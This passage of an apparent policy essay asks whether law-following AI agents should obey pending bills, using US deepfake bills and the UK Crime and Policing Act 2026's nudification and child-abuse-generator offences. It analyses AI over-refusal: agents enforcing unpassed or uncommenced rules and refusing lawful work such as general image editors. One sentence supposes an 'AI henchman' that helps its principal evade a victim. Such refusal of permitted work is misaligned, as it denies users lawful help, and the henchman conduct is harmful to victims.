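| Consequence | Prison or fine | Prison or fine, and damages | Damages |
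| Latest known stage | In force since May 2025 | House committee, June 2026 | Passed by the Senate only, December 2026 |

A law-following AI would probably have to respect the DEFIANCE Act if it became law, even though breaking it would not be a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues include basic tort law among their priorities, and an identifiable victim's claim for damages is close to basic tort law. The user would face the threat of a lawsuit. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the House version, told reporters that the bill "is not a cause of action against a tech company", according to Roll Call. An AI henchman might therefore warn its principal about the $150,000 in damages and then help anyway if the victim was unlikely to find out.

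### How few bills become law

A Congress lasts two years, and the current one ends at noon on 3 January 2027. A bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires, however far it has progressed. A member of the next Congress can introduce the same text again, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning.

An earlier version of the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate unanimously on 3 December 2024. Two weeks later, Senator Ted Cruz was still pressing the House to act before the session ended, as The Star reported in *Texas Senator Ted Cruz races to pass ban on AI revenge porn* (2024). The House did not pass it in time. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in the new Congress, and it became law 167 days after the first Senate vote.

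The DEFIANCE Act began in much the same way, passing the Senate in 2024 but getting no vote in the House. The Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, during the outcry over Grok. In November, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described it as stalled, and by early December the House had still not voted. An agent that began obeying the bill at its first Senate vote would by now have followed it for more than two years, even though it has not become law. The agent could not have predicted from Senate support which of the two bills would succeed.

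Most bills never reach a vote in either chamber. Congress numbers its bills and laws in sequence, which gives a rough success rate. In the Congress of 2023–24, members introduced more than 15,000 bills and enacted 274 public laws, a rate of less than 2 per cent. This understates how often proposals succeed, because members often introduce the same text in both chambers and leaders fold small bills into large ones. Even if the true rate were several times higher, most bills would still fail.

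LegiScan's *US HB9155* shows that House bills in the present Congress had reached number 9,155 by 4 June 2026, and PolicySoup's *S. 5129 (119th)* shows that Senate bills had reached 5,129 by 23 July. At the earlier rate, fewer than 300 of these more than 14,000 bills would become law. An agent that obeyed every introduced bill would be obeying more than 13,000 that never took effect.

An AI agent could not obey every pending bill, because members of opposing parties introduce bills that contradict each other. Some bills would also repeal existing prohibitions, and an agent that treated one of these as already law would help with conduct that is still illegal. If the agent obeyed only the bills that add prohibitions, it would follow stricter rules than any Congress has voted for. Any member can introduce a bill without a colleague's support, so under such a policy one politician could change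 what millions of people's agents refuse to do.

### When a court strikes the law down

Even after a legislature passes a deepfake law, a court may block it. On 17 September 2024 California's governor signed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI-generated content about elections and took effect at once. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice, sued the state. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of the law on 2 October because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In August 2025 he ruled that the law did violate the First Amendment.

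An agent following the in-force rule might have refused to help with an unlabelled parody for those fifteen days. If it had obeyed the bill from its introduction in February, it would have refused for more than seven months, much of that time during an election campaign, because of an unconstitutional restriction.

Sexual deepfakes are easier to regulate than political parody. According to the Congressional Research Service, six state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent, most of them under the strictest constitutional test. It notes that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions share features with those laws, such as a demanding mental-state requirement and an exception for matters of public concern. But these laws concern distribution, so the state decisions do not answer the different free-speech question that a federal offence of making a fake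 and keeping it would raise.

A court may reject only part of a ban. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down parts of a 1996 statute on sexual images of children because they covered images made without any real child. It left in place a provision on altered pictures of real, identifiable children, which the challengers had not contested. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* cites the case as a warning to states drafting broad AI laws. A ban on fakes of real people therefore has a better chance of surviving than one that also covers invented people, but an agent that obeys a broad bill early also follows any parts a court would later strike down.

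### Law as authority and law as evidence

People can treat a law as authority or as evidence. A law has authority if its enactment is itself a reason to obey. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such reasons "content-independent" because they do not depend on the merits of what the law requires. For example, a driver should keep to a 30 mph limit even if she thinks 35 would be just as safe. A law can also be evidence that many people, some of them well informed, judge some conduct to be harmful. This evidence has to be weighed against other considerations, which can outweigh it.

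A bill has no authority over the public because the legislature has not yet adopted it. It can still be evidence of agreement, and the bills on sexual deepfakes are unusually good evidence. The DEFIANCE Act had 70 House co-sponsors, 35 from each party, when UA.News published *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Unanimous consent in the Senate is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that no senator objected, not that every senator examined the text and voted for it.

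A bill's failure to pass is also weak evidence that members of Congress think deepfakes are harmless. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who sponsors the House version, said in July that the bill was frozen because her name was on it, according to *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026). This is the sponsor's own explanation, and in January she had called her talks with the House leadership encouraging. But if she is right, the delay is little evidence of what House members think about deepfakes.

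A supporter of early compliance might reply that the colleague in the picture suffers the same injury whether or not Congress passes anything. This is true, and it is a good reason for the agent to refuse. But it would be just as good a reason if nobody had ever introduced a bill, so it gives the bill no authority. If the House doesn't vote, the DEFIANCE Act will lapse in January. An agent that refused because of the bill would then have to start making the pictures and stop again when somebody reintroduced it, while an agent that refused because of the harm would have no reason to change.

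The harm argument revives O'Keefe and colleagues' worry about developers choosing an agent's values. A developer accused of imposing its staff's politics can point to the bills' equal numbers of Republican and Democratic co-sponsors as evidence that both parties support the general judgement that non-consensual sexual deepfakes injure people. That support doesn't extend to every clause. Few people would say, for example, that an actor who consented by text message suffered harm because she had not signed a form.

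### The pending ordinance doctrine

The pending ordinance doctrine in American zoning law looks like a precedent for early compliance. Courts in some states apply it to let a town refuse a building permit because the project would break a zoning rule that the town is considering but has not adopted. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled in *Boron Oil Co. v. Kimple* (1971) that an ordinance is pending once the municipality has resolved to consider a particular rezoning and has advertised public hearings on it. Other states protect the applicant. In Washington State, for example, the rules in force when a builder files a complete permit application generally govern the project.

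The doctrine exists to stop owners from rushing to build before a restriction takes effect. Zoning changes usually leave existing buildings alone, so without the doctrine a town may have to live with such a building for decades. Deepfakes present a similar problem. A ban on making them could not punish someone for a picture made the day before the ban took effect, and a picture that has spread online may be hard to remove. If users rushed to make fakes before a known deadline, an agent would have some reason not to make them.

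H.R. 1941 would fail the Pennsylvania test by analogy, because it has been introduced but there is no sign that the House has resolved to consider it or advertised hearings on it. The DEFIANCE Act comes closer, since one chamber has passed it, but it has waited in the other for most of a year. Neither bill has a date on which it will become law, so users have no deadline to beat. Unlike an AI developer, a town council that refuses a permit is protecting its own power to finish a decision it has begun. The property owner can also challenge that refusal in court, while an AI developer's users have no comparable appeal.

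The doctrine is also law in force. Courts have given pending zoning rules a limited legal effect, so a Pennsylvania official who considers one is applying present law. An agent following the in-force rule could also consider one when advising a builder there. No comparable American doctrine gives a pending criminal bill legal effect against private conduct, so the agent would have no such doctrine to apply to H.R. 1941.

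## Announced, then rewritten: the British ban on nudification tools

The American bills may never become law, but Britain's ban on nudification tools did, less than five months after the government announced it. These tools turn an ordinary picture of a person into a fake nude. The ban's terms changed before it passed. In December 2025 ministers described a ban on tools that make such pictures without the person's permission. The offence that took effect on 29 June 2026 also covers tools meant for pictures of consenting adults, unless the supplier can prove that it took precautions against misuse. An agent that followed the ban as announced would have obeyed a different rule from the one Parliament passed.

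### From the strategy to the Act

Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led an independent review of pornography regulation, was among those pressing for a ban. On 9 December 2025 the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have made it an offence to possess software designed to create non-consensual nude images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

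Nine days later the government published its strategy on violence against women and girls (VAWG) and announced a ban of its own, aimed at suppliers. Ministers promised in a press release, *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy*, to ban tools that produce fake nudes of real people "without their permission" and to let the police pursue the firms and individuals behind them. They gave no wording for the offence, no maximum sentence and no start date. In *Government VAWG Strategy*, the charity Glitch welcomed the ban but thought it would have to cover app stores and search, and was waiting for detail. In January ministers still described the target as companies that supply tools for making non-consensual images, according to The Independent's *Creating non-consensual sexual images to become illegal amid Grok AI backlash*.

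The government published its clause on 23 February 2026. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the two ministers (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) presented it as an answer to both the strategy and Bertin's Committee amendment. They wrote that the clause would cover apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not the people in the pictures had consented. Consent now mattered only to a defence that required the supplier to prove it had tried to prevent non-consensual use.

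Bertin still wanted the law to cover people who keep the software. The text she put to a vote on 2 March, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), contained two offences. One covered possessing, obtaining or storing software "whose primary purpose" was to create or alter intimate images of another person. The other covered any software if the person holding it intended to make such an image. Neither offence mentioned consent, though a defendant could prove a reasonable excuse. Peers voted for the possession offences, as Solicitor News reported, and the offences were part of the bill for a time.

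They did not make it into the final Act. The bill went back to the Commons in April, where the government's ban was Lords amendment 255, according to Valerie Vaz MP (2026). Parallel Parliament records that on 16 April, 13 days before Royal Assent, the two Houses were still replacing neighbouring provisions on taking down intimate images. Section 99 of the final Act contains no possession offence, and the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, updated on 19 May, lists none.

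| Version | Conduct covered | Role of consent | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 18 December 2025 | Creating and supplying tools | Part of the description of the ban | Not stated |
| Government clause, 23 February 2026 | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | Relevant only to the defence | Three years |
| Bertin's amendment, 2 March 2026 | Possessing, obtaining or storing software | Not mentioned | Magistrates' court limit |
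| Section 99, 29 April 2026 | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | Relevant only to the defence | Three years |

An agent that treated the December announcement as law would have had to guess most of the offence's terms. It could not have known whether the ban would cover people who keep the software, whether a general image model would count, or whether consent would matter. Suppose a film studio asked it to build a tool for creating nude scenes from photographs of consenting actors. Under the announcement, the agent would probably have helped. Under section 99, the tool is a generator of intimate images, and whoever builds it needs to be able to prove that it has adequate safeguards. Early compliance can therefore be too lenient as well as too strict, because the agent may adopt a narrower rule than the final one.

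By late February the agent could read the clause in full. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* sets it out as the government tabled it, and the wording of section 99 matches. An agent that obeyed the clause from that day would have followed the eventual law for 126 days before it took effect, but it could only have learned this afterwards. In March the bill also contained the possession offences, and nothing in the text indicated which provisions would survive. An agent obeying the whole bill would have refused to help users install or store the software, then stopped refusing when the offences were removed. For those weeks it would have enforced a rule that only the unelected chamber had approved, so the argument from legitimacy would have given it little support.

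### How much notice developers had

Royal Assent settled the wording of section 99, but the section was not among those that started automatically on 29 June, so its start date had to be set by regulations. Kingsley Napley's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's page of commentary, said in a post of 28 May that the whole Act would take effect on 29 June. Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* was more accurate, explaining that much of the Act would start on dates yet to be appointed. Ministers then chose 29 June for section 99 too, so an agent relying on Kingsley Napley's page would have had the correct date without knowing that it depended on regulations.

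The regulations S.I. 2026/689 brought section 99 into force. TSO's *Daily List no. 126* (2026), a list of official publications, dates the printed version to 1 July, two days after the offence began, though the regulations may have appeared online earlier. The Home Office's *Circular 004/2026* (2026), in which the department told its partners which provisions had started, came out at 16:24 on the day the offence began, 29 June.

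Ministers must have made the regulations by 29 June, but the exact date is uncertain. Levitt had described 21 days between signature and commencement as standard practice for new criminal offences. If ministers followed that practice, they signed by about 8 June, and developers had three weeks to withdraw a product or improve its safeguards. Otherwise, developers may have had only days.

The government gave clearer warning of other offences in the same Act. Wells's *UK government to ban porn depicting strangulation and incest from November* reported the start date of 6 November in advance and quoted Davies-Jones's advice to anyone holding the newly banned material to "delete it". Those offences cover possession, so people had to get rid of the material before that date to avoid committing one. A company already selling an image tool was in a similar position in June.

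After the start date, the law firm DWF published a guide for police forces to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The guide listed image generators among the provisions in force. On the Act's weapons measures, DWF warned against officers "acting on anticipated powers rather than provisions in force". This applies the in-force rule to the police. They have a stronger reason to follow it than an AI agent does, because an officer who uses a power too early may unlawfully arrest somebody or seize property, while an agent that refuses early only withholds help.

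### What section 66I forbids

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66I. The offence covers four acts: making a tool for generating purported intimate images, adapting something into one, supplying one, and offering to supply one. The Act's word for the tool is a "thing".

Any one of the four acts is enough. A programmer who builds an undressing app makes it, even if the client never launches it. Somebody who modifies a general image model for the same use adapts it. A website can offer to supply the result before it has any customers. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so model files can count, and so can a website where users upload photographs without downloading software.

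The prosecution must prove that the developer made or supplied the tool, and that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would say he did so for use as a generator. It does not have to prove that he intended anyone to make fake nudes. A developer who called his app a fashion tool could still be convicted if its functions and advertising showed otherwise.

The main defence requires the defendant to prove that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to create intimate images without consent. This is the only place where the consent of the person depicted affects the offence. The developer of a tool for consenting performers cannot rely on his customers' good intentions alone. He would need measures that stop other people from misusing it, such as checks that the person in the photograph has agreed. The Act does not list the steps, but a developer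 who omitted even one reasonable step would not meet the defence.

The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and anyone sentenced to at least 12 months is also subject to the notification rules for sex offenders. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it or connived at it is guilty too. The offence also covers acts by British nationals and companies abroad. There are separate defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom.

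A company that merely transmits data does not commit the offence, nor does one that stores a user's files without knowing they contain a generator and promptly removes them once it finds out. This partly answers Glitch's question about app stores. A store might be protected if it did not know what an app did, but probably not if it had reviewed and understood the app.

### Undressing apps and general image editors

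A dedicated undressing app is an easy case because it has one function, which its developer advertises. A general image editor is harder because people use it to remove backgrounds, retouch portraits and try on clothes, but the same model may also be able to produce a fake nude without safeguards.

Bertin's "primary purpose" test would have excluded most general editors from the first of her two offences. The government's clause has no such threshold. The words "for use as a generator" suggest that the ability to produce intimate images is not enough, since a reasonable person would not say that a company supplies an ordinary editor for that use. But the test depends on all the circumstances, which can change after a product is released. The Grok images, for example, came from a general chatbot. If section 66I had been in force in January 2026, a prosecutor could have argued that anyone who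 knowingly kept supplying the service unchanged was by then supplying it for use as a generator. The company could have replied that most of what Grok did had nothing to do with such images. The section does not specify how much of a product's use must involve intimate imagery for the prosecutor's argument to succeed.

The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on whether the clause complied with the European Convention on Human Rights, does not discuss general image editors. The departments acknowledge that the prosecution need not prove a guilty state of mind, since the offence is one of strict liability, and that the defendant must prove the reasonable-steps defence. Both features bear on the right to a fair trial, but the departments consider them acceptable because the prosecution must still prove the conduct and satisfy the reasonable-person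 test, and because the developer knows best what precautions he took. They add that making the prosecution disprove the defence would greatly limit its ability to prosecute.

On property rights, the memorandum accepts that the ban may affect businesses that make or supply generators, but treats the interference as proportionate because they have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. This argument is convincing for a company with strong filters, but less reassuring for a small developer whose editor has weak ones, because he cannot be sure whether he needs the defence. He doesn't need it if the prosecution fails to prove beyond reasonable doubt that his editor is caught by the reasonable-person test. Otherwise, he must prove on the balance of probabilities that he took all reasonable steps.

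A law-following agent helping that developer faces the same uncertainty, which would remain even if section 66I had been in force for years. Waiting for the start date removes doubt about when the offence applies, but courts will have to decide how broadly to interpret it.

### An undressing app for launch in July

On 20 May 2026, a user in England asks a coding agent to finish an undressing app for launch on 10 July. The app has no safeguards. Parliament has passed section 99, but the government's factsheet, updated on 19 May, doesn't say when it takes effect.

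Section 66I treats building and supply separately. Building the app counts as making it, which the section forbids from 29 June. Any further work from that date is an offence, even if the agent began in May. Launching the app on 10 July is an offence no matter when the code was written. If the agent finished the app on 20 June and the user then left it on his laptop, neither step would breach section 66I, because the building ended before 29 June and the section does not cover possession. Under Bertin's amendment, keeping the app would have become a crime as soon as her offences took effect.

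Suppose the agent knows the start date when it gets the request, and refuses on 20 May because the launch on 10 July will be a crime. Although section 66I will not start for another 40 days, the agent is correctly applying the in-force rule, not complying early, because it judges the launch by the law that will apply on the planned date. If the user had asked for a launch on 10 June, the same reasoning would have given the agent no ground for refusing under section 66I.

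One could object that the agent should build the app in May and refuse only when the user tells it to go live. A human programmer who wrote the same code in May would not commit the new offence, and the user might still cancel the launch or add safeguards. The objection works for a request to build with no launch date, because section 66I does not yet forbid building. It is weaker here because the user has made the July launch part of the task. An agent that accepted the whole task, knowing it would have to refuse the last step, would mislead the user and waste seven weeks of his time.

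Existing law on assisting crime may provide another ground. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person in England can commit an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime that he intends to assist or believes someone will commit. It is doubtful whether this covers help given before the assisted conduct became criminal, so an agent should not tell the user that the Act already makes it illegal to build for a July launch. But creating an intimate deepfake without consent had been an offence since February. A programmer who finished the app in May, believing that customers would use it to commit that offence, might be assisting a crime under existing law.

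In reality the agent had no start date on 20 May. If ministers had taken as long to start section 99 as they took to start the creation offence, it would have come into force in mid-December, after the July launch. A refusal based on the chance of an earlier start depends on a forecast, so it belongs to the staged rule. Under the in-force rule, section 66I alone gives the agent no reason to stop building in May. The agent should tell the user that Parliament has passed a ban, that launching will be an offence if the ban has started by 10 July, and that it will check again before releasing anything.

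The agent should check for commencement regulations regularly during the seven-week task, and always immediately before a release. If the regulations appeared around 8 June, a check then would show that the launch would fall after the start date, and the agent should stop preparing for it. An agent that relied on what it had found in May could release the app on 10 July without knowing that it was committing an offence in the fictive sense.

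The user might try to avoid the problem by moving the launch to 22 June. Section 66I would not forbid releasing the app that day, but an app run as an online service would still have customers on 29 June, and each new use would probably count as supply. Similarly, for the Act's pornography offences, International Business Times UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reports that the Ministry of Justice regards possession as a continuing act, and PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) advises that it makes no difference when someone obtained the material. An agent that launched the app on 22 June would have to take it offline within a week.

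The agent should still refuse to build the app in May. The app's purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent, and the harm to them is a reason to refuse on any of these dates, regardless of the law.

### A photo editor on the same timetable

Suppose that on 20 May the user asks for help with an ordinary photo editor, again for launch on 10 July. It changes backgrounds, lighting and clothing, and it blocks nude images of real people. Section 66I does not forbid building it in May, and probably does not forbid supplying it in July, because a reasonable person would be unlikely to say that the company supplies it for making fake nudes. If a court disagreed, the company could still rely on its safeguards. Knowing the start date gave the agent a reason to refuse the undressing app, but it would not give a reason to refuse this editor. Refusing because the editor might produce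 a nude if its filters failed would be over-refusal, since it would replace the Act's test with one of technical capability.

The pending offence still affects the work, because the company can rely on the defence on 10 July only if it has taken all reasonable steps by then. The agent can use May and June to build and test filters, keep records of the results and set up a way for people to report misuse. This is preparation for the law rather than early obedience to it, and it deprives nobody of anything lawful. If the agent stopped work on the editor at Royal Assent, the company would lose time it could have spent making the editor safer.

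If tests in early July show that users can easily get past the filters, the agent should advise the company to postpone the launch. If the user asks the agent to remove the safeguards on 1 July, it should consider whether doing so would adapt the editor for use as a generator, which became an offence two days earlier. Making the same change on 1 June would not have breached section 66I, but releasing the altered editor on 10 July might.

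## Passed without a start date: the British offence on child-abuse image generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* forbids AI models and other tools made to produce images of child sexual abuse. It became law on 29 April 2026, the same day as the ban on nudification tools. That ban took effect two months later, but the government's legislation website still listed section 72 as not in force after almost four months. An agent has overwhelming reasons to refuse work on such tools or images whether or not section 72 is in force, so the start date mostly affects what the agent can truthfully say about the law.

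### What section 72 forbids

Section 72 adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A. It is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is a thing made or adapted for use in creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images or making them easier to create. As in the nudification offence, a thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service.

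The Act takes its definition of the images from older statutes. It covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph but may be computer-generated. The definition also includes "prohibited images", a category Parliament created in 2009 for drawings, cartoons and other pictures that do not look like photographs.

The offence is stricter than the one for supplying a nudification tool. It carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison rather than three, covers people who only possess a generator, and applies regardless of consent. A developer also cannot avoid conviction by proving that he took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

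Defendants have a defence if they can prove that they received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. The second defence covers possession and supply but not making or adapting, presumably because people who adapt a model for this use know what they are doing. Investigators, the intelligence agencies, Ofcom and internet companies have much the same protection as under the nudification ban.

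In its 11 May factsheet on the child-abuse measures in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government said the offence "will not criminalise" AI developers, because it is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images. Section 72 contains no exemption for developers as such. Their protection comes from the words "for use". A company that builds a general image model has not made it for creating abuse images, even if an offender could later adapt it. An agent that ignored those words and refused all work on image models would refuse some work that the section will not forbid even once it is in force.

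Section 73 creates a parallel offence for Northern Ireland, and section 74 creates one for Scotland. The Scottish version covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs, so a tool for producing drawings falls outside it. Each version has its own start date, so adapting the same model could become a crime on a different day in each of Leeds, Glasgow and Belfast.

### Its status in December 2026

The website's copy of 25 August labels section 72 "Prospective", meaning either that it has never come into force or that nobody has yet appointed a date. Ministers had already brought other parts of the Act into force by then, and more followed. Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for housing providers, reports that a third set of commencement regulations, dated 2 September, brought the anti-social behaviour measures in sections 1 to 6 into force on 26 October. A Ministry of Justice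 circular then announced that some pornography and child-abduction offences were in force. Powell's *MOJ circular* of 9 November lists section numbers from the Ministry's circular, and 72 is not among them.

This evidence doesn't prove that section 72 was still not in force in December. The contents page of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* incorporates changes up to 6 November and lists one start date that the editors had not yet added to the text, for section 242. Section 72 could be missing from that list because the editors had already added its start date. The safest conclusion is that the offence had not started by late August and that no later announcement of a start has come to light.

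The government does not explain the delay in its factsheet or give a target date. Levitt's general reasons for leaving commencement to regulations, such as preparing the criminal justice system, could apply here. Ministers may also be waiting because the Act lets them authorise organisations to hold these generators for testing. If the offence took effect before that power, a tester without another defence could commit a crime by keeping a model. This would be a sensible reason to wait, but ministers have not publicly given it.

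### The images were already illegal

Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to pseudo-photographs in 1994. The government therefore stated in the factsheet, published 12 days after Royal Assent, that abuse images made with AI were already illegal to make, possess or distribute, but that the models optimised to make them were "not currently illegal". So the government did not treat the passage of section 72 as making the models illegal.

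| Conduct in England | Under older law | Under section 72, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Making a photorealistic abuse image | Offence | No change |
| Possessing such an image | Offence | No change |
| Adapting a model to make such images | No specific offence | Offence |
| Keeping the adapted model | No specific offence | Offence |
| Supplying the model to someone expected to use it | Possibly assisting an offence | Offence |

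Suppose that in December 2026 a user in England asks a coding agent to adapt a model to produce child-abuse images. Even if section 72 is not yet in force, a human programmer who did this would probably be committing the offence of assisting a crime under the Serious Crime Act 2007, because making the images has been a crime for decades. With the undressing app, it was doubtful whether that offence covered help given before the launch became illegal, but that doubt does not arise here. Under the fictive test, the agent should therefore refuse.

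The agent could also refuse because of the harm to children. The factsheet describes offenders using generated images to groom and blackmail children. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. According to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. These counts depend partly on how much material the IWF finds, but a child whose face appears in such an image is harmed whether or not the numbers are rising.

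An agent that began complying with section 72 at Royal Assent would have treated it as binding for 216 days by 1 December, or for about 22 months if it had started when ministers announced the offence in February 2025. In almost every case it would have refused the same requests as an agent that follows laws only once they are in force. Guessing the final law would also have been easier than with the nudification ban, which changed between announcement and Act, because the central prohibition and the five-year maximum stayed the same.

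Complying with section 46A early would change an AI's behaviour only in marginal cases. The AI would wrongly tell a user that keeping a model was already an offence. It might also refuse to help a child-protection organisation examine a model that the organisation was not yet forbidden to hold, although Parliament intended to provide a way to authorise such work.

### The argument from legislative legitimacy

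O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to morality as a constraint on agents partly because elected legislatures make the law. Supporters of early compliance can say that section 72 already has this advantage. The offence was in the bill from its introduction in February 2025, both Houses had more than a year to examine it, and Parliament approved the final text. Unlike the sponsor of an American bill, a developer who cites section 72 relies on a completed democratic decision that the conduct should be a crime. That decision cannot lapse at the end of a session, and a minister cannot rewrite it.

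But in section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Parliament let the Secretary of State choose the day section 72 takes effect. It could have made section 72 start automatically, as it did with some other sections. A developer who respects Parliament's vote on the offence but ignores its vote on commencement is favouring one part of the Act over another, though the offence has no more legitimacy than the commencement provision.

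Parliament's second decision was to let a minister determine when people become liable to prosecution for adapting a model to produce abuse images. It did not decide that adapting a model this way should remain permissible until then. An agent that refuses to help doesn't prosecute anyone, so it leaves the minister's power intact. It would interfere with that power only in a loose sense, by holding users to a prohibition before the minister had imposed one.

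Parliament passed section 72 but expressly left it to somebody else to bring it into force, so a developer cannot cite Parliament's authority to say that the conduct is already illegal under that section. Nor does the missing start date mean that Parliament approves of a user's request. The vote can still reassure people that the developer's view of the harm is not eccentric, and the American bills could be used as evidence in the same way.

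### What an uncommenced Act requires of ministers

The leading case on statutes without a start date is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Fire Brigades Union*. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided it in 1995. The case concerned payments to victims of violent crime. The government had made these payments since 1964 under the royal prerogative, the powers ministers hold without a statute. In 1988 Parliament passed provisions that gave victims a statutory right to payments based on the damages a court would award, and left the Home Secretary to set the start date.

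No Home Secretary ever brought these provisions into force. In 1993 Michael Howard's department announced that it would not do so and would instead use the prerogative to introduce a cheaper scheme, with fixed sums for each type of injury. Trade unions whose members were at risk of violence at work challenged both decisions.

The judges rejected the argument that Howard had a legal duty to start the 1988 provisions. Parliament had let him choose when to start them, and a court could not order him to pick a date. However, the judges held by three to two that the power to choose a date carried a continuing duty to consider whether to use it. Howard could not renounce that power, and he acted unlawfully by setting up a rival scheme that assumed Parliament's version would never start. The two dissenting judges thought this took the courts too far into a matter between ministers and Parliament.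 Parliament then settled the dispute in 1995 by passing a new Act that allowed a scheme of fixed payments and repealed the 1988 provisions.

On this reasoning, the Home Secretary must keep genuinely considering whether and when to bring section 72 into force, and could not lawfully rule that out while the section remained on the statute book. But nobody could get a court order requiring it to start by January. The judgment also doesn't oblige the public to comply with an offence before it takes effect, so it doesn't make section 72 a legal reason to refuse an ordinary user.

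An uncommenced section matters more if the agent's principal is a minister. Suppose the Home Office asked an agent to draft an announcement that the government had permanently abandoned section 72, without any plan to ask Parliament to repeal it. A law-following agent should warn that the announcement would probably be unlawful. The minister's duty to consider commencement already exists, even though the offence is not yet in force, so the warning would not be early compliance. An agent for the government and an agent for a private user may therefore both obey only the law in force and still have to treat the same uncommenced section differently.

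### An Act that ministers never started

*Fire Brigades Union* is mildly encouraging for defenders of early compliance, because it means ministers cannot treat an Act as a mere suggestion. The history of age checks for pornography is less encouraging. Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017, which received Royal Assent on 27 April 2017, would have required commercial pornography sites to ensure that under-18s in the United Kingdom could not normally see their content. Ministers brought some preparatory provisions into force, such as those for appointing a regulator, but the duty on websites never took effect.

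The government missed its first target of April 2018, then announced that the age checks would begin on 15 July 2019. It postponed them again less than four weeks before that date because it had not notified the European Commission of the technical rules, which EU law required it to do. On 16 October 2019 Nicky Morgan, the culture secretary, told Parliament that the government would not commence Part 3 and would pursue the same aim through wider legislation on online harms. That legislation became the Online Safety Act 2023, which provided for the repeal of Part 3 and created different age-check duties. Those duties took effect in July 2025, more than eight years after Parliament first voted for age checks.

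Suppose a company selling lawful adult films had used an AI agent to run its website in 2017. If the agent had complied from Royal Assent, it would have blocked British visitors or made them prove their age for almost two and a half years before Morgan abandoned the plan. For most of that time it would also have had to invent the details, because Parliament did not approve the regulator's guidance on acceptable checks until December 2018. Parliament also approved rules that month exempting many sites on which less than a third of the content was pornographic, a threshold the agent could not have learned from the Act alone.

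A staged rule would also have done badly. It would have given the law the most weight in June 2019, when the announced start was only weeks away, so the agent might have imposed checks just before the government postponed them. An agent following the in-force rule would have prepared the site for the checks but kept them switched off.

The case for acting early on age checks depended more on the statute than the case for acting early on section 72. Keeping children away from pornography is a good aim, and a site could have adopted checks voluntarily for that reason. But people who shared the aim disagreed about how to achieve it, particularly since checks can require adults to give identity details to a website or a contractor. Lawyers distinguish conduct that is wrong in itself from conduct that is wrong because a law forbids it. Adapting a model to produce abuse images is wrong in itself.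 Running a site without one particular system of age checks was much closer to the second kind, so an agent that imposed the checks early on the company and its customers had little justification besides a law not yet in force.

### How commentators misread the 2026 Act

An agent checking the status of section 72 would have found much wrong or incomplete information. The most common mistake was to apply one date, 29 June 2026, to the whole Act, when it was right for only some sections, including the nudification ban.

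Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) made that mistake. A month before the date, it stated that the Act "now criminalises" copying an intimate picture that its sender had shared only temporarily. McKnight (2026), a partner at the criminal defence firm Lawtons, was a little more cautious and described the offences as "anticipated" to start on 29 June, but her list included the same copying offence and one of taking intimate photographs without consent. Both are in Schedule 13 to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the official copy of 27 July, four weeks after the supposed start, still marked them as prospective.

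Professional bodies and other firms also simplified the Act's commencement. The Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences told its members that the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* "comes into effect from 29 June 2026". In July Forbes Solicitors wrote that the Act "was enacted" on that day, confusing commencement with Royal Assent two months earlier. Mondaq's *The UK Crime And Policing Act 2026* also said the whole Act came into force on 29 June. Its subject was section 250, on the criminal liability of companies, which did start then. A company lawyer could safely have relied on that date for section 250, but an agent that applied it to section 72 would have been wrong.

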